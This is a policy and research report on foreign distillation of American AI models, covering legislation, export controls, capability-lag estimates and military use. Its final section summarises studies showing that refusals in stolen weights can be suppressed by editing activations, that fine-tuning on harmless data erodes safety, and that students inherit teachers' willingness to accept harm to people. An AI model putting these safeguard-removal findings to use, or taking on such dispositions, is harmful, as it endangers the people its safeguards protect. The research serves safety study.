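The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would direct the government to identify, punish and deter foreign companies that distill American models without permission. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on April 22, the day before the White House issued NSTM-4. By mid-November it was still not law, and *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was urging Congress to pass it.

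Critics object to how the bill defines the offense, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a report from Taiwan. The definition relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, private contracts that a company can rewrite at will. The critics want the offense to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and they want protection for safety research and open models. The bill would also create a public list of attackers. The critics fear that the government would compile it from AI companies' accusations without checking them, so they ask for a published summary of the evidence against each name. The errors in the September advisory suggest that such summaries would be worthwhile.

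A second, more modest bill followed in October. Its sponsors, who come from both parties, want NIST, the federal standards institute, to write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

The government's strongest existing tool is the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organizations that American companies need a license to supply with controlled goods. As of mid-October, the government had not added any organization to the list for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, but for helping to modernize China's military.

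Several other American measures could be mistaken for responses to distillation. On October 19 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies for stealing trade secrets. *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the case concerned Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of taking the company's AI secrets. This was theft by an insider and didn't require querying a model. At about the same time, Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry protested both measures in one statement, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

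A rule on computing power may hurt the accused laboratories more than either. On November 15, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced that it would restrict remote access to advanced American chips in data centers outside China (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect four days later and applies whether or not a company has distilled anything. The Business Times reports that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Just Security had warned that putting the laboratories on the Entity List would leave them free to rent chips abroad, a gap the new rule is meant to close.

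## How far copying spreads AI capability

If Chinese laboratories keep up with American ones mainly through distillation, which means training on American models' answers, closing their false accounts should slow them down. If they would keep up without distillation, restricting their supply of chips will do more. The US government is trying both without a reliable estimate of how much distillation contributes.

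### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number for each model. Benchmarks vary in difficulty and few models have taken all of them, so a plain average would mislead. The index instead assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on its general ability *C*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *d*)))

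Here *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability a model needs to score 50 percent, and *s* is how steeply scores rise with ability. Epoch fits *C*, *d* and *s* to all known scores at once.

Epoch AI measures a lag by taking the followers' best model on a given day and finding how long ago the leaders' best model was at the same level. From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 4 months behind the best closed ones, whose owners don't release the weights. In a separate analysis, Epoch found that Chinese models had been on average 7 months behind American ones since 2023, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months.

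The two averages are closer than they look. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The four-month figure also comes from a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model's lead is statistically significant. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months.

A later estimate concerns Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026. The blogger scaling01 (2026) used preliminary test results in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* to place it between two OpenAI models from February and March. Other measures put K3 much closer to the frontier or further from it.

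| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, ECI | Since 2023, with models up to December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Kimi K3 and American models, ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
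| Kimi K3 and American models, FrontierMath | July 2026 | More than 7 months |

The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to short programming problems and to tasks that a model carries out as an agent. K3 is good at programming but much weaker on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

These lags measure how old the equivalent American model is. A follower can take longer than that to match the best current model if that model was a big step forward. Projecting recent trends, scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would need nine to eleven months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had introduced in April.

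The ECI probably underestimates the gap. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that American companies don't always release their best models. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6. OpenAI has since released it, and Z.AI's next flagship model is behind schedule, so the gap may well have widened by late 2026.

### Why a lag does not show its cause

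A follower can stay close behind a leader without copying its outputs, because knowing that a method works, and roughly what it involves, saves a lot of searching. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had come fairly close to reproducing it, although little information about its design was public. The team's program scored about 80 percent on a standard measure, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2.

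War on the Rocks calls distillation a major driver of the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. It cites a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The American lead there shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. But voters may find it hard to tell good models apart. Epoch reports that they preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, only about 56 percent of the time.

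Another approach is to look for a sudden acceleration in Chinese progress. The blogger scaling01 found that Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. The American agencies say the distillation campaigns began by late 2024, so the timing doesn't match well. Chinese developers may also have trained their models for the kinds of task the index measures, and scaling01 looked only at the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories. Scaling01 doesn't consider the estimate particularly good either.

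To learn what distillation contributed, one would need to know how large the lag would have been without it.

### The case that distillation is central

Three American agencies have called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese companies' development work. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, naming engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other factors.

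CNAS gives the fullest argument for the official view. It reasons that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation unless it was worthwhile. This shows that the benefits exceed the costs, but the costs are low. Enough GPT-4o output to fill R1's fine-tuning set would cost $64,000, which a company might well spend for a modest improvement.

CNAS also points out that China has a less developed industry for selling expert-written training data and practice environments for reinforcement learning. Chinese developers may therefore depend on American models for such material. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher at Zyphra, which also distills other models, thinks Chinese developers could replace this material by hiring experts. American laboratories pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and Millidge sees no shortage of such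 experts in China. He thinks Chinese laboratories prefer to query models because it is much cheaper and less trouble than hiring people.

How much a company needs other models' answers may depend on what data it owns. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories rely on distillation because they are short of data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from other parts of the business. The article adds that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies distilling its models. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the biggest distillation campaign, so having plenty of data evidently doesn't stop a company from wanting more. Alibaba may still need it less than an independent laboratory does.

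The argument about computing power is stronger. When a Chinese laboratory asks Claude to solve a problem, the computation runs on American chips. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February that distillation is a shortcut to more computing for anyone, and that getting into a banned service is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips and setting them up. The benefit also lasts, because a laboratory can reuse a good answer. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained a Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

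Kyle Chan, in testimony to the House committee on China in April 2026, presented distillation as one of several ways Chinese developers save computing power. He also described quantization, which means storing a model's weights as less precise numbers. Moonshot designed one of its models to run with 4-bit weights, which makes it cheaper to operate.

### The case that it is only a start

Lambert and Millidge both think distillation is useful early in post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into one that solves problems. They think most of the improvement after that comes from reinforcement learning.

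A small calculation shows how distillation can help without being essential. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In an invented example, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of a success to learn from. If distillation, or training on a stronger model's solutions, raises the success rate to 5 percent, the model needs only 59. Distillation therefore cuts the number of attempts about fiftyfold, but the developer could also pay for the extra attempts. The model needs outside help only if it never succeeds on its own.

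Millidge writes that getting those first successes is rarely the main obstacle. Developers have more trouble building varied practice tasks that a model cannot cheat on and checking its answers reliably. DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports this, since it learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, but it practiced mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. Millidge's argument is weaker for tasks such as writing a good report, where a developer may need a strong model just to judge the attempts.

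Lambert took a firmer position this summer in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, arguing that distillation probably helps most when a developer starts work in a new area, such as a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. The developer still has a great deal of filtering, retraining and reinforcement learning to do afterwards. Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time because reinforcement learning now accounts for a larger share of a model's final performance.

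The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert reports that the leading open projects have had trouble improving their training by switching to stronger teachers, and that a smaller model sometimes works better. American agencies claim that Claude Fable 5 helped train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect because the two models came out only 37 days apart. Moonshot has denied building K3 through distillation.

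A student can also surpass its teacher if its developer trains it well in ways other than distillation. The White House's April memorandum said that models built by unauthorized distillation do not reproduce the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM-5.1 as an example. Lambert notes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was at one time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes this largely to good distillation from Opus.

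### How much computing distillation saves

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI has tried to estimate the benefit of distillation by asking whether it could make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

Epoch's main evidence comes from models that DeepSeek made by training several sizes of Qwen2.5 on R1's outputs. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score severalfold on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The distilled models' scores on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, also show that smaller models lose some capability.

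| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion weights | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student's MATH score alone overstates how much of R1's capability it learned. On GPQA, where each question has four possible answers, it scored only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing. It seems to have learned methods for solving familiar kinds of problem, but it had less room for scientific knowledge.

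Epoch says in one note that this was distillation in the strict sense, using R1's full probabilities. In another note, it counts 800,000 written examples, about 4 billion tokens, which sounds more like ordinary training on text. If it was ordinary training, the result is more relevant to rivals, who can only collect text. But DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, while customers of American companies usually see at most a summary of the model's reasoning.

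Broader tests suggest a smaller benefit. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch treats the factor of six as an upper limit. OpenAI's mini models seem to have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. They score only slightly worse on many tests, but often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

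Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation narrows the computing gap by "several times" but does not close a tenfold one. If it saved a factor of three, for example, a company with a tenth of a rival's computing would perform as if it had about a third. That is a large benefit, but the company would still be short of chips. By this estimate, Lambert underrates distillation when he says it is not a crucial factor, and the American official who called it the main reason for China's progress has not shown that it is.

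A follower gets this benefit partly because someone else has already trained the teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues worked out how best to divide computing between teacher and student, and found that distillation has an advantage when a teacher already exists or will train many students. A laboratory that had to train its own teacher for a single student would not have that advantage.

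### The experiment that would settle it

CNAS describes a test that would measure how much distillation contributes. A researcher would train one Chinese developer's base model twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without it. Any difference between the two resulting models beyond the normal variation between training runs would be due to distillation.

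A fair test would need another run, in which the developer replaces the distilled data with the best substitute it could get, such as answers from open models or from Chinese experts. Removing the data without replacing it would exaggerate the effect of a ban, since the developer would look for other data. If Lambert and Millidge are right, the model trained on substitutes should perform about as well as the one trained on answers from American models.

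Outsiders lack the materials to measure how much distillation improved a model. The developer holds the base model and the rest of the training data. The distilled answers came from several American companies' services, and none of those companies has the full set. CNAS puts the cost of full-scale training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result might also go out of date, because developers keep changing how they use other models.

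Chinese laboratories could run smaller versions of the test themselves, and may have done so when deciding which data to keep. Anthropic could also run part of it by training an open-weight model on the answers it sent to the suspicious accounts and measuring the improvement. This would leave out whatever else the laboratories did with those answers.

If the gap between American and Chinese AI grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was American companies cutting off false accounts or the American rule against renting advanced chips overseas. The rule took effect in November, at about the same time as the companies were tightening their safeguards, so a slowdown in Chinese progress would not clearly show how much that progress had depended on copying.

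### From one copy to many

Distillation spreads capability further when the copier publishes the student model's weights, as most leading Chinese laboratories do. Anyone can then run the model, train it further or use its answers to train other models. The laboratory that paid for the original answers doesn't have to do anything more for this to happen, and cannot stop it.

Later copiers also get better access than the laboratory that queried the American model. They hold the student model's weights, so they can use its full output probabilities and methods such as on-policy distillation, and the American company has no record of the copying. But they can extract only what the student learned, so they can't recover from it abilities that it failed to pick up from Claude.

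American companies benefit from this too. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the American laboratory Thinking Machines trained the base version of its Inkling model independently, then started fine-tuning it with synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, so Inkling may have learned some of what it knows from Claude, though nobody outside Moonshot could say how much. Sequoia also reports that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026.

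A ban on querying American models becomes less effective as open models improve. Lambert thinks developers may choose open models as teachers simply because they are easier to work with. A developer that can get good enough answers from Kimi has little reason to open false accounts with Anthropic, except to copy skills that no open model has yet.

### Chinese military research

*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews dozens of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, a research organization in Washington. A later Reuters report, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), covers more than 80 papers and patents. The two reviews are not independent, because Cheung had analyzed over 60 of those documents and shared the research with Reuters, which found about two dozen more cases.

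Some of the papers clearly describe training on an American model's answers. Researchers from Unit 96941 of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize computer code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. They wanted a model that could run entirely inside military networks because they considered outside services unsuitable for classified material. Reuters says the unit works on intelligence and cyber warfare, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the missile force.

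Other papers use distillation only to shrink a model. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, for example, made an image-processing model small enough for a drone. A smaller model could matter a good deal to an army whose drones have to work without a radio link, but it isn't evidence of copying from American companies.

Cheung's review also has some errors. Three footnotes cite the wrong papers, judging by their titles. A claim about commands hidden in pictures of tanks is footnoted to a paper on watermarks, a claim about removing watermarks to one on classifying text, and a claim about a text classifier trained with Claude to the one on hidden commands. Cheung also presents a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide a copied model's origins, but its title describes planting a hidden flaw in a model that several parties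 train together. In the summary, Cheung calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese AI, but in the conclusion he describes its role as "not decisive".

The table separates experiments from systems closer to use. It includes reports on Chinese models whose debt to American ones is unknown.

| Work | American model involved | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of China's armed police | InstructGPT wrote eight answers to each question, and people corrected the weaker ones | Published experiment |
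| PLA Unit 96941 | GPT-3.5 summarized code | Published experiment, meant for military networks |
| North University of China | Claude 3 Haiku wrote training examples for a text classifier | Published experiment, with social media monitoring as a proposed use |
| Academy of Military Sciences | None reported | Target recognition tested in simulated operations at sea |
| PLA Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan | Unknown, through DeepSeek | Working with a company on a system |
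| Russian military developers | Unknown, through Qwen and DeepSeek | Adapting models for use in Ukraine |

The experiments with American teacher models used old or small models. Cheung argues that because publication takes one to two years, the papers show the least that Chinese researchers can do now. That is reasonable, but the delay doesn't show whether anyone deployed these models.

Procurement requests are evidence of the Chinese military's demand for AI. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, cites an analysis of more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 that found the military wanted AI for command, intelligence and targeting. It also cites an earlier Jamestown report that PLA documents included requests for tools based on DeepSeek's models and that trials had begun. The requests and trials show that the PLA wants these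 tools and has some to test, but not how well they work in combat.

### Russian use of Chinese models

Published weights can reach an army that took no part in the original copying, as they have in Russia. Wildeford and Bearman summarize a February 2026 CSIS study, which found Russian military developers adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models for use in Ukraine. The developers run the models on computers cut off from outside networks to process intelligence, analyze reconnaissance and model the battlefield situation. American companies cannot see or stop this use.

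Wildeford and Bearman conclude that when distillation strengthens Chinese models, it also strengthens the Russian military. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. Without distillation, Russian developers would probably be using somewhat weaker versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, which might be good enough for summarizing reports. The effect would be larger for tasks that only the newest models can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software.

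### What copying does to a lead

China needed twelve years after the F-22 entered service to field its own stealth fighter, but only about five months to produce a language model comparable to an American one. Even so, a lead of a few months can be substantial. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that the best models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a developer five months behind the leader has a model that can complete tasks less than half as long.

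A shorter lead makes it harder for a company to earn back the cost of building a model first. Suppose a company earns an extra $500 million a month while no rival can match its new model. If copying cuts the lead from seven months to four, the company earns $1.5 billion less. Wildeford and Bearman argue that American companies have to recover their training costs from customers, while a copier with lower costs can undercut them or give its model away.

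Copying has not visibly discouraged investment so far. Epoch reports that American companies are building data centers that will cost tens of billions of dollars each. Followers such as MiniMax and Z.AI use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to find out for themselves what works.

A leading company can protect its advantage by keeping its best model private and using it to develop the next one. Rivals cannot query a private model, but the company gives up the income from selling access to it. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will stop selling access to its models, because the business is too important. Companies may still delay a release or limit it to selected customers, which would make public comparisons of models less reliable.

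Followers can also use their models for research. CNAS notes that MiniMax credits one of its models with helping to train itself. If copied programming skills speed up a laboratory's research, the laboratory keeps part of the benefit even after it loses access to the model it copied.

Wildeford and Bearman warn that distillation can also make Chinese developers look more independent than they are. They compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when American politicians wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. If a crisis ended Chinese access to American models, China would keep the models it already had, but its next ones might take longer to develop than the current lag suggests.

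## What happens to safety properties in a copy

A copy of a model may have most of the original's abilities and few of its safeguards. Researchers have tested this on small models, and the outcome depends on where a safeguard is located and on the copying method.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, separates external safeguards from trained refusals in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI measured the abilities of several American models with their external safeguards switched off and their trained refusals still active. A model also has broader dispositions, such as how readily it accepts a risk to people to finish a job, and these can affect decisions that no refusal covers.

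| Safety property | In stolen weights | In a distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| External safeguards | Absent unless the thief builds new ones | Absent unless the developer builds new ones |
| Trained refusals | Present until somebody removes or erodes them | Present only if the student learned them or already had them |
| Broader dispositions | Present, and may survive some retraining | May carry over, even through answers unrelated to safety |

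### Stolen weights

A thief can weaken a stolen model's refusals by training it further or by editing the weights directly. CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards no matter how well it resists manipulative prompts, and the same must be true of people who run stolen weights.

One reason is that refusals can depend on a small part of a model's internal activity. Researchers found in 2024 that when a chat model reads a harmful request, its internal numbers shift in a characteristic direction, and that it rarely refuses without this shift. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed the shift in two open models while they were running. The share of harmful test requests that the models answered rose from 1 to 94 percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 4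 to 92 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and nearly all the answers were still coherent. Both models are small and fairly old, but in July 2026 CAISI still described open-weight models as vulnerable to such methods.

Someone who holds a model's weights and wants to keep its safeguards can get some help from the model itself. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes how researchers got open-weight models to reproduce material resembling the examples from their last stages of training. A new model trained on this material recovered part of the original's performance. The method requires control over the exact format in which a prompt reaches the model, which a chatbot's customer lacks but someone with stolen weights would have.

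### Students trained on harmless answers

A company that distills Claude to improve its own model's programming will ask Claude about programming. Few of the answers will be refusals, and the company has no reason to keep those, so its model gets almost no examples of when Claude refuses.

Most students start from a model that already refuses some requests, and further training can weaken those refusals. A student can therefore end up unsafe because the teacher's safety did not transfer, because its own safety eroded, or for both reasons. A developer could fix the first problem by adding refusals to the training data, but that may not be enough to prevent the second.

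In December 2025, Jahan and Sun tried to copy Meditron-7B, a medical model, for about $12 (*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*). They sent it 48,000 medical questions from public collections and trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on 25,000 of the answers, all harmless. They then gave Meditron, the copy and the original Llama model 50 dangerous medical requests, such as how to forge a prescription, and later 5,000 more that another model had generated. An automatic classifier judged the replies.

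| Measure | Meditron, the teacher | Llama before training | Llama after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to 50 requests | 66% | 46% | 86% |
| Substantive answers to the same 50 | 14% | 78% | 94% |
| Unsafe replies to 5,000 requests | 49% | 48% | 65% |

The classifier labeled the teacher's and student's replies differently on ten handwritten requests, and each time the student's reply was the one labeled unsafe. Jahan and Sun conclude that the student acquired the teacher's medical skill but not its safety.

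The figures support a narrower conclusion. On the larger set, Meditron was no safer than the untrained Llama, so it had little safety to pass on. Its two scores on the smaller set are also hard to reconcile, since a model that gave a substantive answer to only 14 percent of the requests should not have produced unsafe replies to 66 percent. The student was also not a very good copy, since by one measure the untrained Llama's answers to ordinary medical questions were closer to Meditron's. The experiment is better evidence that training can erode safety, because training on 25,000 harmless answers made Llama more likely to give dangerous ones.

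*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, September 2026) isolates erosion more cleanly. The researchers distilled larger models into smaller ones from the same family, using a standard set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. The smaller models had already learned to refuse. The researchers varied only the format of the training examples, using either plain text or the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. They tested all the smaller models with the chat template, as a normal user would encounter them.

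| Student and test | Harmful requests answered before | After plain-text training | After chat-template training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The teacher seems to have had little to do with the loss. Gemma answered 53.2 percent of the SORRY-Bench requests after training on the data set's own answers in the chat format, without any teacher. Developers have a reason to choose the riskier format, because it improved the students' ordinary answers more.

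Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, but their figures suggest that the combination of the teacher's and student's formats matters more. Gemma answered 18.3 percent of the harmful requests when only the student used the chat template, and 16.9 percent when only the teacher did. The large increase appeared when both used it.

Learning to reason from a stronger model may do similar damage. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the safety score was 80 percent for the chat models and 20 percent for the distilled models. If the distilled models began as those chat models, they became less safe during distillation. If they began as raw pre-trained models, they had few refusals to lose, and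 the lower score would mean only that the teacher's answers had not taught them to refuse.

### Training on refusals

An obvious remedy is to include the teacher's refusals in the training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They gave o1-mini about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, each meant to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. They then trained three open models on o1-mini's replies and tested those models on 3,150 other prompts. GPT-4o judged the answers, and people checked a sample of its verdicts.

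| Model | Jailbreak success before | After | Average of repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, the teacher | 3.1% | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | No significant change |

All three students had their own safety training, and it eroded in Gemma and Qwen. The students also did not acquire the teacher's resistance, even though their training data consisted almost entirely of examples of it. Their school mathematics scores fell by 5 to 8 percentage points.

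Zhang, Liu and colleagues think one cause was the way o1-mini declines requests. Another model classified 57 percent of its replies as simple refusals and 33 percent as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive topic carefully without giving away anything dangerous. A small student model may learn from boundary answers to engage with sensitive topics without learning where to stop. When the researchers removed these answers, the damage shrank and in some cases reversed. That makes their explanation more plausible, although they call this part of the work preliminary.

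*DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to judge whether a question about groups of people calls for treating the groups differently. After distillation, the harm appeared in a student model's explanations. The student could correctly conclude that a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic to run its religious education, but justify this by claiming that Catholics have superior moral understanding. Some of the harm came from the teacher model, whose explanations sometimes elaborated on offensive premises.

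The researchers then compared the student's explanations with those it had given before training, and retrained the student on safer versions of the ones that had become more harmful. This reduced the number of such explanations by 72.6 percent. Accuracy ended at 68.8 percent, up from 39.0 percent before distillation. A developer who checks for this damage can therefore repair much of it in a narrow task.

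Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, My LoRD*, present the main evidence that a copier can carry over an original's trained behavior from its answers alone. They argue that ordinary distillation is badly suited to this, because the student only imitates single answers, whereas the developer of the original usually trained it to prefer good answers to bad ones. Their method comes closer to that training:

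1. The student writes two answers of its own to a question.
2. It trains on the original's answer to the same question.
3. The program checks which of the student's two answers this training made more likely, and treats that one as the better answer.
4. Further training makes the better answer more likely than the other, while also pulling the student toward what the original wrote.

The researchers tested this on five language tasks and two alignment tasks, and concluded that a model with 8 billion weights can extract the alignment of a much larger commercial one. "Alignment" here covers everything that makes a model answer as people prefer, so success on these tasks does not prove that the copy kept the original model's refusals.

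They also argue that with enough samples, ordinary imitation would produce the same result as their method. The student would then refuse whatever the original refuses. But the samples would have to include dangerous questions as well as useful ones, and a copier who only wants programming skill won't ask the dangerous ones.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher model's answers can also carry hidden traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning (summarized in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026). They told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Another model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes developed a fondness for cats. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and it also appeared in a Qwen model.

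It mostly requires the teacher and student to share ancestry, meaning that both started from the same weights. A very simple model shows why. Suppose the model's output for an input *x* is the weighted sum *w*·*x*. The student has the weights *w*, and the teacher has the same weights plus a small change Δ that gives it the trait. Their outputs then differ by Δ·*x*. One training step of size η to reduce the difference changes the student's weights by

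η(Δ·*x*)*x*

To see whether this moves the student toward the trait, one multiplies the change by Δ, which gives

η(Δ·*x*)²

Because a square is never negative, imitating the teacher on an input about any subject moves the student in the direction of Δ or, if their outputs already agree, leaves it unchanged.

For example, let the student's weights be (1, 1) and the teacher's (1, 2), where the second weight controls the trait. For the input (1, 1), the student's output is 2 and the teacher's is 3. A step of size 0.1 changes the student's weights to (1.1, 1.1), so the second weight has moved a tenth of the way to the teacher's value. In a student with different ancestry, the second weight might do something else, so moving it would not produce the trait. Large networks are far more complicated, but for small changes they behave roughly like this.

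König and colleagues measured how much of a safety problem can travel this way. They used the models whose refusals they had suppressed as teachers, had them answer up to 1,000 harmless questions, and trained fresh copies of the same models on the answers. They then compared these students with others trained on answers from normal teachers. The transfer ratio is

τ = (rise in the student's rate of unsafe answers) / (rise in the teacher's rate)

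Zero means that nothing transferred, and 1 that the student became as unsafe as its teacher.

| Model | Unsafe answers, teacher | Unsafe answers, student | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

When trained on a normal teacher's answers, the Llama student gave unsafe answers 2 percent of the time and the Qwen student 6 percent. The Llama student kept refusing harmful requests until its teacher had almost stopped doing so, while the Qwen student's refusals weakened steadily. In both cases, something in the teacher's answers made the student less safe. It may not have been entirely hidden, since a model that no longer refuses might also phrase harmless answers differently, for example with fewer warnings.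 The test used only 100 harmful requests, so the figures are approximate.

It is also uncertain how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that subliminal learning results from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and adjusting a small set of added ones. König and colleagues, Jahan and Sun, Zhang and Liu's team, and Budathoki and colleagues all used LoRA. A large laboratory has the resources to train all of a student's weights, and its results might differ. OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so outsiders cannot tell whether those cases involved LoRA.

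### Dispositions and hidden triggers

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, October 2026) found that a disposition can pass between models of different ancestry. Tang and Yen used 22 short scenarios to make two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people for the sake of a goal and the other less willing. The versions' general knowledge and refusals hardly changed. Both then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that every version could solve. None of this material contained harmful requests or refusals.

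They trained three smaller models on the answers and tested them on ManagerBench, where a model in charge of some operation must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. These are the shares of cases in which the two most affected students avoided the harm:

| Student | Taught by the harm-avoiding version | Taught by the harm-accepting version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
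| Granite-4.1-8B, made by IBM | 51.5% | 28.1% |

The teachers scored 56.3 and 24.9 percent, so most of the difference between them reappeared in the students. The effect was weaker and less regular when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a Mistral model as the teacher.

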